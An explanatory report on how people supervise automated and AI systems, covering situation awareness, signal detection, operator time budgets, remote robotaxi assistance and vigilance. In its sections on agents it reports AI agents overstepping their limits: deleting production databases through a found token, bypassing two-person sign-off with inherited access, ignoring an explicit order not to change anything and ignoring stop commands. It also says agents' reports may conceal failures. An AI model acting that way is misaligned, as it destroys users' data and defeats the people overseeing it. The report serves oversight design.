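# Supervising highly automated AI systems: how operators notice rare events and regain situation awareness

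## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

In human supervision of automation, a machine carries out a task while a person watches, ready to correct it, stop it or take over. Pilots have long worked this way with autopilots, as have control-room staff in chemical plants. Radiologists, software developers and employees of robotaxi companies now supervise AI systems. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, call the person supervising the operator, whatever their job title. Lawmakers have come to rely on this role, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, and warn that it can fail easily.

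One such operator, a remote assistance agent for the robotaxi company Waymo, was working in Novi, Michigan, on the morning of January 12, 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened. In Austin, Texas, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights strobing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the report in March.

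### Situation awareness

To answer well, the agent needed situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed the standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US study of people working with AI in military operations, adopts it. The definition has three levels. The first is perceiving the things that matter in a situation, which in Austin meant seeing the lights and the stop arms. The second is understanding what they mean, which required knowing that they oblige a car on the far side of an undivided road to stay where it is. The third is projecting what will happen next, which meant foreseeing that a child might step into the road and that answering "No" would set the car moving. The prompt covered only the signals, so the agent had to supply the second and third levels.

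Each level can fail separately. Four cars had already passed the bus, and an agent who glanced at the scene could have concluded that the signals were off, though nobody has established that this one did. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on answers from seven self-driving companies and raises two other possibilities. An agent might see an outdated picture, which would be a failure of perception, or might lack a US driver's license and see the signals without knowing the rule. Half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas and needs only a local license. An outdated picture seems the less likely of the two when the bus is standing still, because Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay to its US centers at about 150 milliseconds. The delay could still be much longer on one bad connection.

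Situation awareness also has to cover the automated system itself. The National Academies include the system's status, its likely performance and the information it has. The agent in Michigan, for example, needed to know whether the car would check a wrong answer against its own cameras. All seven companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car followed the agent's wrong answer.

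### In, on and out of the loop

An operator is in the loop when the system waits for their decision before it acts, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they supervise and can stop or change it. The "loop" is the control loop of engineering, in which a controller senses the state of a process, acts on it and senses the result. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people respond more slowly and less well when they must take over from automation they were not actively working with.

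Studies use "out of the loop" differently, which matters when comparing them. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control and credit Endsley and Kiris (1995) with an early formal account. They found that specialists in their working group disagreed about what the loop was. They define the loop in driving by physical control and monitoring. A driver who steers and monitors the road is in the loop, one who monitors without steering is on it, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of it. By that definition, a remote agent who never touches a steering wheel cannot be in the loop, even though the car in Austin stood waiting for the agent's reply.

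A person can also move in and out of the loop from minute to minute. Waymo says its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle; they answer requests, and the car may use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. An agent is therefore out of the loop until a request arrives, and must then make a decision about a scene he or she has not been following.

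When AI operations run too fast, or involve too much data, for people to manage by hand, the National Academies do not expect people on the loop to be able to intervene before automation errors occur. People may still be able to switch the automation off, or change how it behaves, in an outer control loop, where they may have ample time to act. For driving, Merat and colleagues describe an inner loop of steering and braking that runs in milliseconds to seconds, a middle loop of maneuvers such as lane changes that takes seconds to minutes, and an outer loop of route planning that takes minutes to hours.

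Correction in an outer loop comes after the first errors, and it may not work. In December 2025, after reports of its cars passing stopped school buses, Waymo notified the US road safety regulator of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. In the Austin incident a month later, the car stopped and drove on only after receiving a person's answer, so a better bus detector alone might not have helped. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that by November 2026 further incidents had led federal regulators to investigate whether the fix worked.

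The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes real-time oversight as the critical window for intervening before a system's output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). This works in a benefits office where no decision goes out until an official has signed it, but not for a fleet of machines that act within milliseconds. Anyone setting up a supervisory post has to settle early on whether the system will wait for the operator. If it will not, and its errors cause harm quickly, the operator can limit the damage and prevent repetition but should not count as protection against the first error.

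### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why the operator's job is hard. It discusses process plants and, to a lesser extent, flight decks. Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the difficult ones. Broadly, the operator must check that the automation is working and, when it is not, either take over or call someone more experienced.

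Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. People also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but are likely to have neither.

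Operators also lose knowledge of the process when they rarely use it. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

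An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly step in has had no such preparation and can act only on minimal information. Remote agents at a robotaxi company have the same problem. Their driving skills may fade little, since they hold driver's licenses and many presumably drive to work, but having no time to get a feel for the situation is a serious handicap.

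Bainbridge thought that checking an automated system was a nearly hopeless job for a person. One reason is that attention drifts when almost nothing happens. Another is that the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person, taking in more variables and working faster. The person therefore cannot verify each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis it should approve them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. The job is also both boring and responsible, which she considered one of the worst combinations. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She also saw an irony in the fact that the most successful automated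 systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* makes its argument with examples, and she did not test it as a whole. In a 2017 tribute with the same title, Strauch, a retired accident investigator, judged the problems she raised still unresolved. The argument already had some experimental support when Bainbridge wrote it. Strauch recalls that Wickens and Kessel had found people better at detecting failures in a system they controlled by hand than in one they only monitored. Evidence from one field does not automatically apply to another, and Merat and colleagues cautioned that people often asserted the same effect for automated cars without concrete evidence.

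Endsley later generalized the problem as the automation conundrum. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of several decades of research, she argued that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when necessary. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists the causes as complacency when nothing goes wrong, too much trust in the automation, and boredom. All of them get worse as the automation improves. Operators can lose situation awareness this way within a single shift, whereas the skill decay that Bainbridge emphasized happens over years.

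Despite the conundrum, better automation can still make the operator and system together safer. In an invented example, a system makes 100 serious errors a year and its operator catches 80, so 20 get through. An improved version makes 10 errors, and the operator, now less attentive, catches 3, so 7 get through. A manager who assumed that the operator would still catch 80 percent of errors would wrongly expect only 2 to get through.

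### Hits, misses and false alarms

Discussing success rates requires the vocabulary of signal detection theory, which describes how an observer tells real events from normal ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. A hit is a real fault that the operator reports, and a miss is a real fault that the operator lets pass, as the agent did by answering "No" in Austin. If nothing is wrong, reporting a fault is a false alarm and letting the output pass is a correct rejection.

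The table gives invented counts for two operators who each review the same 1,000 actions of an AI system, 20 of them faulty.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 | 10 |
| Misses | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | 17 |
| Correct rejections | 882 | 963 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1.7% |
| All judgments that were correct | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
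| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | 1.1 |

B scores much better on the share of correct judgments but misses half the faults. An operator who reported nothing for the whole session would score 98 percent on the same measure.

Sensitivity, written d′, is how well an observer can tell faults from normal cases. At zero, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains, the observer cannot tell them apart at all. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting. A and B see equally well, but B wants to be surer before speaking up. The formulas, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for people checking AI-assisted work, are

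d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12. With few faults in the sample, an operator may catch all or none of them, and the formula then yields infinity. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults, and to treat false alarms in the same way, so that three catches out of three count as 3.5 out of 4.

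Low sensitivity calls for better information, a better display or more training, whereas a misplaced criterion calls for changing what the operator stands to lose by speaking up. This is because a sensible criterion depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms and on how rare faults are. The design of an AI tool can also shift the criterion without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes evaluations that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI for overlooking this.

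A low d′ is not necessarily the operator's fault. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available to the operator, and the operator must notice them and interpret them correctly. If a camera image does not show the stop arm, the operator cannot see it, however carefully they look. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the operator and the display, and one miss, such as the one in Austin, is not enough to tell whether the operator, the display or the criterion was at fault.

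### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through many steps of its own, such as searching files, writing and running code or sending messages. The first difference between supervising an agent and supervising an autopilot is what counts as a fault. An autopilot holds a few quantities at values the pilot has set, so the pilot can check for a fault by comparing, for example, the actual altitude with the selected one. An agent told to tidy up a customer database has no such reference value, so its operator has to look for what signal detection theory would call a signal without having a full description of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences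 and failures in advance.

The operator of an agent also has to monitor long text rather than dials: the model's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it calls and the inputs it gives them, and its messages to other components. This text appears faster than anyone can read it carefully. Bainbridge had warned that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow. Agents commonly meet neither condition. Their accounts of what they did can also mislead, since the stated reasoning may not be what led to the action, and a report may conceal a failure. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents work together.

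The agent's operator has one advantage over a pilot. An agent can often wait at an approval prompt (a request for permission to take one action), for hours if necessary, while an aircraft cannot stop in flight. This helps only if the agent asks before taking a consequential action, since it may be impossible to restore deleted files or reverse completed payments.

Finally, the person who oversees an agent is usually also its user. This can happen with other systems, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool and also reports its errors, but with agents it is the norm. The user wants the job finished, yet has to decide at every prompt whether to hold it up. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which users keep approving actions but stop checking them closely. They also argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They make this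 argument in a position paper, and it rests partly on users' own reports and on studies of other kinds of automation. The conflict of roles is easier to establish, because a developer who pauses to examine a doubtful command delays their own work.

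## Working out whether a person can act in time

A developer can pause an agent for as long as it takes to examine a command, but operators of other systems may have a few seconds, or no time at all. Before anyone starts the job, a planner can work out whether the operator will have enough time by listing the events the operator must catch and comparing, for each one, the time available with the time a person needs.

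### Listing the events

It helps to start from failures that have already happened, because a purely imagined list will have gaps. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They use "agent" broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants. Four of the kinds bear directly on timing, and one incident can count under several. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it. In 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed, and in another 42, the people affected could not get the damage undone or put right.

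Of the 60 incidents that left no time to intervene, 54 involved systems that took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or observed. These counts come from two public databases that rely on press reports, so they do not show how often each kind of failure happens. The list of kinds is more dependable, because a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over contained 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing kinds.

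For each kind of event, the planner can write down a concrete example for the system, such as "the agent deletes live customer records while clearing out test data" or "the agent keeps sending emails after I tell it to stop". Each entry needs to include the earliest sign the operator could notice and the last moment when acting would still prevent the harm.

### The time budget

The time between that earliest sign and that last moment is the time available. The operator uses it up by noticing the sign, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting, and some of it is lost while signals travel between the system and the operator. Supervision can prevent the harm only if

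t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(signal delay) < t(available).

The planner should use the times of a slow operator on a bad day, because if a typical operator only just acts in time, roughly half of all attempts will come too late.

A car at 72 mph covers about 32 meters a second. If the driver supervising its automated driving system can first see a stopped vehicle at 150 meters, the car will hit it in 4.7 seconds without braking. Hard braking on a dry road, assumed to be 7 meters per second squared, stops the car in 74 meters, so the driver must be on the brake within about 2.4 seconds. An attentive driver may manage this, but one who looks down at a phone for two seconds almost certainly will not. Measured takeover times vary so widely that planners should not count on the fast ones. In 2024, cars using Ford's hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on highways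 in two fatal crashes.

A remote operator would have even less time. The median one-way delay for Waymo's centers abroad is about 250 milliseconds, so a car at 72 mph travels 16 meters while an image reaches the Philippines and a response returns. Worst-case delays matter more here than medians, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey could not get them from every company. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox reported 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice.

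For advice, the time a person takes to respond matters far more than the transmission delay. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Markey that if nobody answers, Aurora's driverless truck would carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the senator that the average time from a car's request to the agent's answer is "a matter of seconds" and that it does not design these requests to help with real-time collision avoidance. This design choice is right, because a process that takes several seconds cannot prevent a crash less than five seconds away, and the car has to avoid it without help.

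An operator may have no time at all to stop a destructive computer command. In 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that a single call to the hosting provider, Railway, was enough, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Someone watching the screen would have had about nine seconds to see the command, realize that it pointed at the live database and cancel it. Cancelling may not have been possible, since Railway carried out such calls immediately. A person can only approve a command like this beforehand or limit the damage afterwards.

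Requiring approval beforehand works only if the command can't bypass it. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent the deletion straight to an old programming interface. The dashboard that people use already had a 48-hour window for undoing the same action. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a similar bypass at Amazon, where a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access. The agent was therefore able to avoid the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

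The time to act also includes the time to reach a control that works. A user who worked on AI alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting her email in bulk and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, without effect. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She had noticed the problem, understood it and decided to act quickly enough. For each event on the list, the planner should check that the stop control works from wherever the operator will be.

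### One operator, many systems

An operator who supervises several systems may be busy with one when another needs help, and the wait then has to go into the time budget. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out, in 2003. As *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula,

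fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to attend to the robot. A robot that can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can handle ten of them.

Olsen and Wood followed this up in *Fan-out* (2004) with a method for measuring fan-out. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots leveled off at about eight in their experiments with simulated robots on a search task. They suspected that this number depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 experiments found some tasks with no such plateau. Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 vehicles is therefore not unreasonable in itself. If a request takes an agent 30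 seconds, then under the formula each car must be able to go about 21 minutes between requests.

Fan-out assumes that requests arrive one after another. In practice, several arrive at once and some have to wait, a problem studied in queueing theory. Waymo's agents work as a pool. A car's request goes to any free agent with the right certification, who returns to the pool after answering. The average number of busy agents is the number of requests per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. The table assumes 70 agents on duty, 3,000 vehicles and 30 seconds per request.

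| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests per hour | Agents needed | Agents to spare | Average wait of requests that have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | 45 | 0.7 seconds |
| 2 | 6,000 | 50 | 20 | 1.5 seconds |
| 2.7 | 8,100 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 12 seconds |
| 3 | 9,000 | 75 | none | keeps growing |

The waits in the last column come from the standard model for random, independent requests, in which the average wait is the handling time divided by the number of spare agents. At three requests an hour from each car, 600 more requests arrive each hour than 70 agents can answer, and after one hour a new request waits more than four minutes. The real queue would grow more slowly because cars that have stopped to wait send no new requests, though they also aren't transporting passengers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which designs a review process for AI output, states the general rule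 that traffic intensity, the work arriving divided by the capacity to do it, must stay below one. With a large pool of agents, waits stay short until the load is close to that limit. Going from one request an hour to two adds less than a second to the wait, but going from two to three makes the queue unmanageable.

The request rates are assumed because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars need help. Waymo's true load may well be lower than in the table, because many vehicles are parked at any given time, an interaction typically lasts only seconds, and the company wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. But only some agents are certified for a given kind of request, so fewer than 70 can answer it.

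### The San Francisco power cut

The average load is also a poor guide when something makes all the cars ask for help at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that the cars coped at first and that the trouble came as the outage lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

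*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could have stopped several times, so the number of stalled cars may be lower, although the figure is sometimes reported as a count of cars. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) says Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

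The phone line for emergency services failed too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. *Flow-by-Flow* warns more generally that a special route for urgent cases has its own capacity, and that a second queue forms when demand exceeds it. Under a state law that took effect for these companies in July 2026, first responders must be able to reach a person within 30 seconds.

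Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. The two are not entirely separate, because Waymo had chosen, when its fleet was smaller, how often the software would request confirmation. Waymo later gave the cars information about power cuts so that they would request it less often. The company also told the city that it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, though it would not say by how many people. Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, which is probably acceptable at dark intersections, since the cars could mostly handle them, but would not be in every kind of scene.

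### How much review AI agents need

When agents wait for approval before acting, a person doesn't have to respond within seconds, but the requests still form a queue. Its length depends on how much of the agents' work a person has to check, and current evidence suggests that is a lot. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tested agents on everyday office tasks. The best one, Astra 6.2 max, solved 68.2 percent of tasks in a single run. Of the tasks it attempted three times, it solved 84.0 percent at least once but only 50.0 percent every time. A manager would therefore often be wrong to stop checking a task because the agent got it right last week. In half of the tasks with mixed results, a failed run included something the agent was required not to do, such as making an offer that nobody had approved.

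The choice of which cases go to a person matters as much as how good the agent is. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and a rule used that confidence to decide which answers went to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent of cases correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent. To meet a reliability target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6 percent. At an assumed ten minutes per review, clinicians would spend about 65 hours reviewing for every 1,000 cases with GPT-5.4 and 49 hours with Sonnet 5.

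Both shares are high for a gain of little more than three percentage points, since perfect reviewers would raise the average that far by seeing a random 13 percent of cases. The shares are probably higher because reviewers make mistakes and because each system had to meet a stricter standard of proof, demonstrating its reliability statistically on new cases. A planner who assumes that reviewers catch everything will hire too few of them.

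An automated verifier can reduce the number of answers a person must check by releasing only those that score above a threshold. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested this on difficult questions. With a threshold of 0.90, the share of answers released without human review rose from 31.7 to 62.9 percent when the AI could revise its rejected answers once, but about one in seven released answers was wrong. With a threshold of 1.00 and up to ten rounds, the error rate fell to 1.5 percent. A low error rate in a small sample may still not be enough evidence for an organization with strict standards.

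Once the planner knows the review load, they need to set a limit on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per person and period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers. The limit guards against approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect but did not study people, so it does not show how many requests cause fatigue.

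### When to take control back

Supervisors also have to decide when to take over a task entirely and when to return it to the agent. Errors often come in clusters, because an agent that has misread a file goes on to act on the misreading. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones. In its simplest form, the incident rate at time t is

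λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tₖ),

where μ is the rate in quiet times, the tₖ are the times of past incidents and φ is the extra risk that each one adds, which fades as it recedes into the past. On records of coding sessions and on a set of agent test runs, models with this memory predicted later errors better than the same models without it. The researchers call the analyses exploratory, and the coding records they tested on contained only 52 incidents.

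They then simulated a project in which a supervisor could work with AI assistance or let the AI work alone. Human control was more reliable but cost more, each handover added a cost, and checking made it less likely that one error led to another. A program learned when to switch, and it did better on the researchers' overall measure of benefits, costs and risk than leaving either the supervisor or the AI permanently in charge. It tended to give the supervisor control after a run of incidents and return it to the AI as time passed without any. Continued checking can be worthwhile even after the work looks fine again, because the risk remains after the visible damage is gone.

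The best share of human control depended heavily on the assumptions, so no single ratio of human to AI time will suit every post. Starting from AI control, the best share was 0.9 percent when incidents triggered few further incidents, 46.4 percent at the baseline and 73.6 percent when they triggered many. When the fixed cost of the human rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline, the share fell from 76.0 to 13.7 percent.

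The model also optimistically assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that an agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31 percent of them. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. Yan and colleagues also leave out emergency stops, so their rule is for allocating attention over a project and cannot replace a stop button.

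### When the time budget fails

If a person cannot act in time, the planner has to change the system, most directly by slowing it down. A driver who sees a stopped vehicle at 150 meters has about 8.2 seconds to start braking at 36 mph, compared with 2.4 seconds at 72 mph. Halving the speed more than triples the time because the car also needs much less room to stop. Designers can build a delay into software. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has held every deletion for 48 hours before making it final.

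That delay also makes the action reversible. Railway managed to recover the PocketOS data, but the customer could not have known it would during the outage, when even the backups appeared to be gone. Undo has limits. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Undo also cannot reverse effects on other people. One agent, while testing what a booking system allowed, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

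Narrowing the task removes events from the list. The token the PocketOS agent found gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. The limit has to be in the permissions, because an agent may not follow an instruction. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 despite an explicit order to change nothing.

A safe default is what the system does when nobody answers. Aurora's trucks and Waymo's cars are supposed to pull over, but Senator Markey's office points out that this assumes they can get off the road without help. In San Francisco, many vehicles did not get off the road, and Stanford CIS, a research center on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Stopping in a traffic lane is a poor default when a whole fleet does it, so the planner should ask whether the default would still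 be safe if every system used it at once.

The remaining choice is to automate the check. In 72 percent of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and usually no agent acted on it. They estimated that a separate AI judge reading that evidence could have reached 74 percent of the failures, and human review 33 percent. A language model read the records for them, and nobody tested the estimates by rerunning the agents with a judge in place. Whatever the exact figures, an automated check has an advantage for fast actions because it can examine every command before it runs, including the one that would delete a database in nine seconds.

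## Why people miss rare events

Operators often fail to notice that something is wrong, even when they have enough time to act, the event is in plain view, and they know what to look for. Three causes account for much of this. People detect a smaller share of events the longer they watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, mainly because they come to require more evidence before they report one. This is called the prevalence effect. Finally, people check a system less when it has been reliable, which is called automation complacency when they check less than its failures warrant. All three lower the hit rate, so a manager who knows only that operators catch 40 percent of faults cannot tell which cause to work on. Even an alert operator can also miss faults that look almost normal.

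### Detection falls with time on watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised, in which observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, an older review written with tank crews in mind, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

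Many later experiments found the same curve. A 1974 review found that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Managers who respond to a missed event by telling operators to stay alert are therefore unlikely to improve detection.

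The vigilance decrement is steeper when harmless events go by quickly. By 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that it does not occur when the signal stays in view until someone responds. A developer following an agent's log as it scrolls past is therefore in much the same position as Mackworth's observers, but one answering an approval prompt is not, because the prompt stays on screen until they respond.

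People can also miss many signals even when their performance stays steady over time. In a series of experiments with complex displays, where any of 6 to 36 sources could produce a signal, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout. Targets are also fairly common in these laboratory tasks compared with real supervision. Grier et al. (2003) report that targets typically make up 2 to 5 percent of events, and note that the share may be lower outside the laboratory.

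### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

In signal detection theory, a falling hit rate can reflect either lower sensitivity (d′) or a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the hit rate alone cannot distinguish the two. False alarms help because a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, but many of the usual tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate d′ and the criterion reliably.

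Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decrement since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (d′). A 1979 experiment by Parasuraman seemed to reconcile them. People listened for 45 minutes to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to detect a tone within a burst of noise, and could judge each burst by itself. Others had to detect a tone slightly louder than usual, which required remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but d′ fell only in the group that had to remember the usual loudness at the fast pace. In 1995, however, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71.

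Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that such losses of sensitivity may be an artifact. Observers in these tasks raise hardly any false alarms, so their false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall. Suppose an observer sees 20 faults and 200 normal cases in each half of a shift, raises no false alarms in either half, and catches 14 faults in the first half and 10 in the second. With the usual correction for small counts, d′, the measure of sensitivity, appears to fall from 3.3 to 2.8. The observer may only have become more cautious about reporting faults. Greater caution would normally reduce false alarms as well as hits, but here there were no false alarms to reduce, so the drop in hits shows up as a loss of sensitivity.

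To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people look for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they mixed in the names of other creatures, which people were more likely to mistake for targets. d′ fell when it was calculated over all the words. When the researchers compared the targets with the other creatures alone, d′ no longer fell, but the criterion still became stricter. Fraulini et al. (2017) replied that the experiment was not suited to measuring changes in either d′ or the criterion in a vigilance task.

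Lapses of attention can also make observers appear less sensitive and more reluctant to report faults. An observer with a d′ of 2 might catch 84 percent of faults and raise false alarms on 16 percent of normal cases. If the observer daydreams a fifth of the time and reports nothing while doing so, these rates fall to 67 and 13 percent. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.6 and a stricter criterion, although the observer's sensitivity and criterion while paying attention have not changed.

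Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, separated lapses from judgments with a model in which the observer is inattentive on a share φ of the trials and then guesses, answering "yes" with probability π. On the other trials, the observer compares the evidence with a cutoff:

P(yes) = (1 − φ) Φ((R − κ) / τ) + φπ.

Here R is the evidence on the screen, κ is the cutoff, τ is the error in the observer's reading of the evidence, and Φ converts a distance on the normal curve back into a rate. The model can separate the two kinds of error because errors of judgment cluster around the cutoff, while someone who is guessing is as likely to miss an obvious case as a doubtful one.

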